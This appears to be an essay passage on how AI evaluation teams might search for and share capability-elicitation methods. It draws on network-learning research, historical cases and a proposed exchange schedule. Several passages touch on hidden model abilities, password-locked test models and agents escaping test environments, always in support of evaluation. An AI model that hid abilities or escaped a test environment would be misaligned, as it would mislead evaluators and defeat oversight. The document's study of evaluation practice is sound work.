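Suppose four teams test the same model for an ability that only an unusual method brings out. Working alone, each has a 30% chance of finding such a method. If the chances are independent, all four fail with probability 0.7^4, or 24%, so at least one team succeeds 76% of the time. If they all adopt one team's approach at the start, they succeed or fail together, and their chance of success is 30%.

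| Arrangement | Chance that anyone finds a working method | Average number of teams that end up with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search separately, never share | 76% | 1.2 |
| All copy one approach at the start | 30% | 1.2 |
| Search separately, then share | 76% | 3.0 |

If the four teams share after the search, they keep the 76% and all of them get the method. Copying at the start spreads an approach before anyone knows whether it works.

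The example assumes that the teams are independent, but evaluators have often worked together, and many use the same toolkit. If the four teams in effect make only two separate attempts, the chance of success falls to 51%. The example also assumes that a team can recognise a working method when it receives one. This is easier in elicitation than in most research, because the recipient can run the method and see whether the score rises, as long as somebody checks for cheating.

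It also leaves out a benefit of sharing during the search. Suppose a working method needs two parts, such as a memory setting and a prompt wording, and each team has a 30% chance of finding each part. A single team finds both 9% of the time, and at least one of the four teams does so 31% of the time. If the teams pool what they find, they have a 76% chance of finding each part and a 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, chance of finding both. Pooling helps because a team that has failed may still have found the part another team needs.

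### Simulated groups that agree too soon

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 people searching for the best combination of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that improved one combination could make another worse. In each round, a simulated person copied the best combination among their contacts if it was better than their own. Otherwise they changed one of their own choices and kept the change if it helped.

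When everyone could see everyone else's answer, the group improved quickly, but soon all 100 had the same answer and no single change would improve it. When they stood in a line and saw only their immediate neighbours, good answers spread slowly and several different ones developed at the same time. The groups in a line were behind at first but ended with better answers.

Scaffold design is probably somewhat like this. In the hypothetical bug-finding test, the tester stopped asking the model for a list of suspicious functions because it seemed useless, and only later doubled the token allowance. The list might have helped with more tokens, but a team that copied her final method would be unlikely to find out.

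*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a philosophy paper by Zollman from the same year, describes a different way for a group to go wrong. Four medical researchers choose between an established treatment and a new one, and they can learn about the new one only by trying it. At first they put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so two of them try it. The new treatment is better, but by chance both trials come out slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. After the four pool their results, their estimates are 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now favor the established treatment, so they never try the new one again or discover their mistake.

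The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times each. Groups arranged in a ring, where each member saw only two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw everything. Among all possible networks of six people, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%. Networks with few connections were more reliable but much slower. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that stubbornness could have the same benefit as poor communication, because people with strong opinions do not give up on a treatment after one bad trial. A group with both stubborn members and poor communication could stay divided indefinitely.

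The group needs enough disagreement for long enough, and cutting communication is only one way to get it, and may not be a good one. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) repeated Zollman's simulations with other numbers. Zollman had given the established treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With six researchers and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage was only about 2 percentage points when the new treatment's rate was 51%, and it vanished at 53%. The ring helped when there were few researchers, small batches of data and hardly any difference between the treatments. Otherwise it only slowed the group down. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing contact is poor general advice, although they accept that temporary diversity helps.

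AI evaluators sometimes have few teams and small batches, but the differences between their methods can be much larger than those Zollman used. Suppose two methods are each run once, on separate sets of 72 programs. If the better method has a long-run success rate of 45% and the other 39%, the better one will score lower in about one comparison in five. If the better method's rate is 59% instead, it will score lower less than once in a hundred comparisons. So a team that finds a very large improvement can tell others at once without much risk of misleading them, but it should be slower to announce that a promising method failed.

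Philosophers often cite the history of stomach ulcers as a real example of Zollman's problem. In 1954 a prominent American doctor, Eddy Palmer, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, because his staining method was unsuitable. According to the usual story, his study persuaded doctors to abandon the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers for about 30 years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before his study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. They doubt that other clear historical cases of harm from too much communication will be easy to find. The danger is therefore well established in simulations but much less so in the history of science.

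### Experiments with people

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the idea on volunteers in 256 online experiments, published in 2012. Groups of 16 searched a map for hidden oil over 15 rounds, and each player could see the choices and earnings of three others. Mason and Watts varied who saw whom, so that news of a good spot travelled quickly in some groups and slowly in others. They had designed the map with the features that were supposed to favour slow networks, but the groups with fast networks did better.

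The conflicting results may depend on what people do with what they see. In simulations, Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) found that slow networks did better when members copied the most successful person they could see, while fast ones did better when members copied the most common answer. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also models people working together on a new answer. In its model, slow networks did better when members mostly copied, and fast ones did better when members mostly collaborated. Groups that collaborated first and copied later got both a good best answer and a good average.

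Two evaluation teams that run a test together are collaborating in this sense, and they can produce a method that neither team had. A team that downloads another's scaffold is copying, and it can produce a new method only if it then changes the scaffold.

The experiment closest to elicitation is probably *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, which had competing groups of data scientists build statistical models. Participants could improve their own solution step by step or replace it with somebody else's, and a leaderboard showed how they compared. Groups whose networks spread information slowly found better solutions, the opposite of what Mason and Watts had found. A team that sees a rival's scaffold at the top of a public leaderboard faces the same choice between making small improvements to its own scaffold and copying the rival's.

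*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers in groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. They had 17 rounds of at most 50 seconds each. Some could see the other two members' latest routes in every round, some only in every third round, and some never. In further trials, a button let each person reload their own best route so far.

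| Sight of others' routes | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found the shortest route | The same, with the reload button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 21.4 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 27.5 | 48.3% | 39.3% |
| Never | 30.5 | 44.1% | 38.1% |

The groups with occasional contact found the shortest route about as often as those with none (48.3% and 44.1%, a difference that could be due to chance), and their average route was as good as that of the groups in constant contact. They therefore got most of the benefit shown in the third row of the four-team table. Even the person with the best route in the group improved most after seeing the others' worse routes, presumably because those contained good stretches that this person had missed, as in the example of the two missing parts.

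A reload button that let people return to their best route with one click removed the advantage. People who had the button tried 20 to 30% fewer different routes. An evaluator who starts every test from last year's scaffold may also try fewer approaches without noticing, even if she never looks at anyone else's work.

A 14-minute route puzzle differs in many ways from a month of elicitation, and the volunteers weren't rivals. Bernstein and colleagues also expect no benefit from breaks if a problem is so simple that it needs little exploration, or so irregular that part of one good answer is useless in another. Elicitation seems to lie between these extremes, because a memory setting that helps with one scaffold often helps with another.

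What people share also matters. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) studied groups of 16 solving a problem that required both collecting information and proposing explanations. When members' contacts were also in contact with one another, the group gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. For evaluators, a broken task or a crash caused by low memory is information, while a view about why the model fails and what to try next is more like a theory. Teams could therefore report faults to each other early and wait before sharing their theories.

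### Open and closed groups in a programming contest

Unlike these experiments, Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani's field experiment, published in 2015, gave people good reason to hold back effort. They ran a two-week programming contest with cash prizes on the real computational biology problem of quickly identifying the gene segments that made up a large set of immune-system sequences. They divided 733 programmers into matched groups. One set of rules let participants see one another's code and scores, and reuse the code, during the contest, while another kept solutions secret until the end.

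| | Intermediate solutions open | Only final solutions open |
|---|---|---|
| Participation and effort | Lower | Higher |
| Average performance | Higher | Lower |
| Variety of technical approaches | Narrower | Wider |

Early disclosure helped people on average because they could concentrate on approaches that already worked. But fewer people took part, and those who did worked less, probably because rivals could use anything they submitted. The groups without early disclosure tried more approaches, and their results varied more.

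The better rule depends on the purpose. A developer that wants all its teams to test competently would value the higher average. For a safety decision, the best method matters more, because one criminal with a better scaffold is enough to make a low score misleading. But the contest doesn't prove that secrecy produces the best method, since reuse can also improve the leading solution. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that contact in the open groups may have been closer to the occasional contact in their own study than to constant contact, which might explain why openness helped.

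Reduced effort is a particular concern for AI developers, because one that expects to receive the others' methods next week may assign fewer people to its own search. Keeping methods secret until a fixed date reduces this temptation, but a team can still do little and wait. Before showing a team the others' methods, the organiser could require a record of what that team tried.

### Cornish pumping engines

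Sharing between competitors has also lasted for decades outside experiments. In the early nineteenth century, Cornwall's copper and tin mines needed steam engines to pump out water, and the coal for them had to come by sea. James Watt's patent had discouraged others from improving the engines until it expired in 1800. In 1811, a group of mine managers had one of their members, Joel Lean, measure their engines and publish the results every month.

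*Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's location, dimensions, working conditions and engineer, along with its "duty", the amount of work it did for its coal:

duty = pounds of water raised × height in feet / bushels of coal burned.

An engine that raised a million pounds of water by 200 feet on 10 bushels of coal had a duty of 20 million, roughly the average in the mid-1810s. By 1840 the average was over 50 million, and one engine had reached 125 million in a special trial in 1835.

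The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, who studied the case in 2004, regards it as an example of "collective invention". Robert Allen introduced the term in 1983 in a study of ironmakers in north-east England, who openly shared the heights of their furnaces and the temperature of the air they blew into them. Each new furnace could build on the results of the last, and furnaces grew from around 50 feet to 80 over about two decades.

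Nuvolari explains the Cornish openness mostly by who gained from it. Investors often held shares in several mines, so an improvement at one could also earn them money at another. The mines sold metal into a large market, where one mine's lower costs did little harm to its neighbours. Engineers worked for several mines and got more work if their engines did well in the *Reporter*. Most engineers stopped patenting their improvements. Richard Trevithick did not patent the important high-pressure engine he built in 1812.

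Mines kept trying different engine designs after the results were published. For about a decade they used both Trevithick's one-cylinder engine and his rival Arthur Woolf's two-cylinder engine, before the simpler one-cylinder design prevailed. Engineers could see from the monthly figures which engines were worth visiting, but a new engine took a long time to build. That delay may have preserved variety, much as slow networks do. AI developers would lack this protection because a scaffold takes only minutes to copy.

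The *Reporter* was not the only cause of the improvement. The end of Watt's patent and the arrival of high-pressure steam would have raised duty anyway, and there was no similar region without a *Reporter* to compare with Cornwall. Engineers also had an incentive to prepare their engines specially for the measurements.

### Know-how trading between steel mills

The economist Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American minimills, which make steel from scrap in electric furnaces, and reported in 1987 that nearly all the companies privately traded know-how with rivals. An engineer with a problem would telephone someone he had met at a conference or a previous job. The other engineer decided whether to help and, if he did, expected help in return one day. Some mills also trained competitors' workers for free.

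Engineers shared information when it was useful to the recipient but not vital to their own company's position, and when the recipient seemed likely to have something to offer later. They did not need a manager to negotiate each exchange. Companies could withhold their most valuable methods without ending the other exchanges.

Nobody measured the results centrally the way Lean had in Cornwall. An engineer found out whether the advice was good by trying it in his own mill. This probably worked because most of the advice concerned specific problems, and it was easy to see whether a furnace had stopped cracking. Von Hippel's evidence came from people who took part in the trading, so it is more useful for understanding how the exchanges worked than for estimating how much steel companies gained from them.

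### Which conditions hold for AI developers

| Condition | Cornish mines | Steel minimills | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained | Investors with shares in several mines, and engineers who won a reputation | Engineers who expected favours in return | All gain from avoiding a serious incident, but some methods also improve rival products |
| Who measured | Lean, for the participating mines | The recipient | Usually the developer itself, sometimes an outside evaluator |
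| What stayed private | Little about performance or basic design | Know-how vital to a company's position | Most prompts, scaffolds and failed attempts |
| How people met | Engineers served several mines | Conferences, former jobs and telephone calls | Job changes, industry meetings and shared evaluators |

The social conditions for sharing look fairly favourable. The field is small, people change jobs, and METR now works inside two rival companies. Some investors also have stakes in more than one developer, as investors did in Cornwall. Google and Amazon, for example, build their own models and have invested in Anthropic.

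Commercial conditions are less favorable to sharing between AI developers than they were between mines. A mine lost almost nothing when another mine pumped more cheaply, but a developer may lose customers when a rival's coding agent improves. Developers could follow the minimills by trading ordinary fixes and keeping their few most valuable methods private. For example, they could share a warning that a harness discards a model's reasoning, but not a scaffold that gives a coding product its advantage.

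Measurement is the hardest condition to meet. Every mine wanted a high duty, whereas developers would rather score low on a test of weapons knowledge. Publishing a ranking of those scores would reward the teams with the weakest elicitation.

A better equivalent of duty would be the share of a known, harmless ability that a team recovers from a test model. The organiser could give every team the same password-locked model, with equal time and computing budgets. If the model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, a team that raises the score to 65% without the password has recovered (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or three quarters, of the hidden ability. A high figure would help a team's reputation without endangering a product launch.

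Like the Cornish engineers, teams could prepare for the measurement itself. They might get very good at recovering abilities hidden behind passwords without getting better at real tests. The organiser would have to vary how it hides the ability, and include some cases where the model needs better tools or more memory instead of further training.

### A schedule for sharing elicitation methods

The research supports letting teams search separately and then exchange what they have found, with at least one more round after that. There is less evidence on how long teams should wait before exchanging. If each of the four teams has a 10% chance of finding a working method in any given week, the chance that at least one team has found one after w weeks is 1 − 0.9^(4w).

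| Weeks of separate search | One team alone | At least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 27% | 72% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 6 | 47% | 92% |

If evaluators have the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary, exchanging methods after three weeks leaves them a week to use what is shared. Waiting until the end of the fourth week would add about 10 percentage points to the chance that somebody has a working method, but nobody else would have time to try it. An evaluator with only four days has little time to search separately, so it would do better to start from the best methods that others have already shared.

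Developers rarely release models at the same time, and they would be reluctant to give one another unreleased ones. They could instead hold a round every few months on a released model or a specially prepared one:

| Stage | What teams share | What they hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Tasks for tuning, scoring rules, known faults in the harness | Ideas about what will work |
| Weeks 1 to 3 | Broken tasks, security problems | Prompts, scaffolds, scores |
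| End of week 3 | Item-level results, methods, failed attempts | Hazardous details and the most valuable product methods |
| Week 4 | Newly discovered faults | Changes still under test |
| End of week 4 | Final methods, and results on tasks nobody has tuned on | The same hazardous and commercial details |

At the end of the third week, each team would send its material to an intermediary before seeing anyone else's. Exchanging material simultaneously would reduce the risk, described in the two-developer example, that one company shares its work and gets nothing back. It would also stop a team that sees a better answer from changing its account of what it had tried. The teams could then spend a day working together on the tasks that no team had solved, since collaboration may produce something that copying would not.

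In the fourth week, each team should add the others' ideas to its own method instead of switching to whichever method scored highest. Otherwise all four teams will spend the week improving the same scaffold. The organiser could also have the teams start from different scaffolds in the first week, to avoid the effect of the reload button. In Palisade's open hacking competitions, teams already made separate attempts but exchanged few ideas afterwards.

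Separate searches take more money and staff time. If each of the four teams used as much of both as the invented tester, together they would spend about $7,300 on model fees and use 280 hours of staff time. Some of that work would be duplicated. A developer could accept the duplication in a test it uses to decide whether to release a dangerous model, but it would be wasteful in a routine check with a method that everyone already knows to work.

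Some information shouldn't wait for the exchange. If a team finds that agents can escape from the test environment, the others need to know that day. They also need to hear immediately about a large, repeatable improvement if one of them is about to make a release decision. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that scientists who all perform the same tests may miss what other tests would reveal, but also that a community can do harm by taking too long to agree on what works. In AI evaluation, that harm could occur if a developer releases a model based on a score that another team already knew was too low.

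An experiment on the schedule itself would need about 165 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 33% and 48% in the route experiment. With two conditions and four teams per group, that is 1,320 teams, far more than the whole field has. Students could act as the teams, using a small model and a task that is inexpensive to run. AI agents could also do so, but copies of the same agent might all try the same thing first, in which case four copies would be much less useful than four independent teams.
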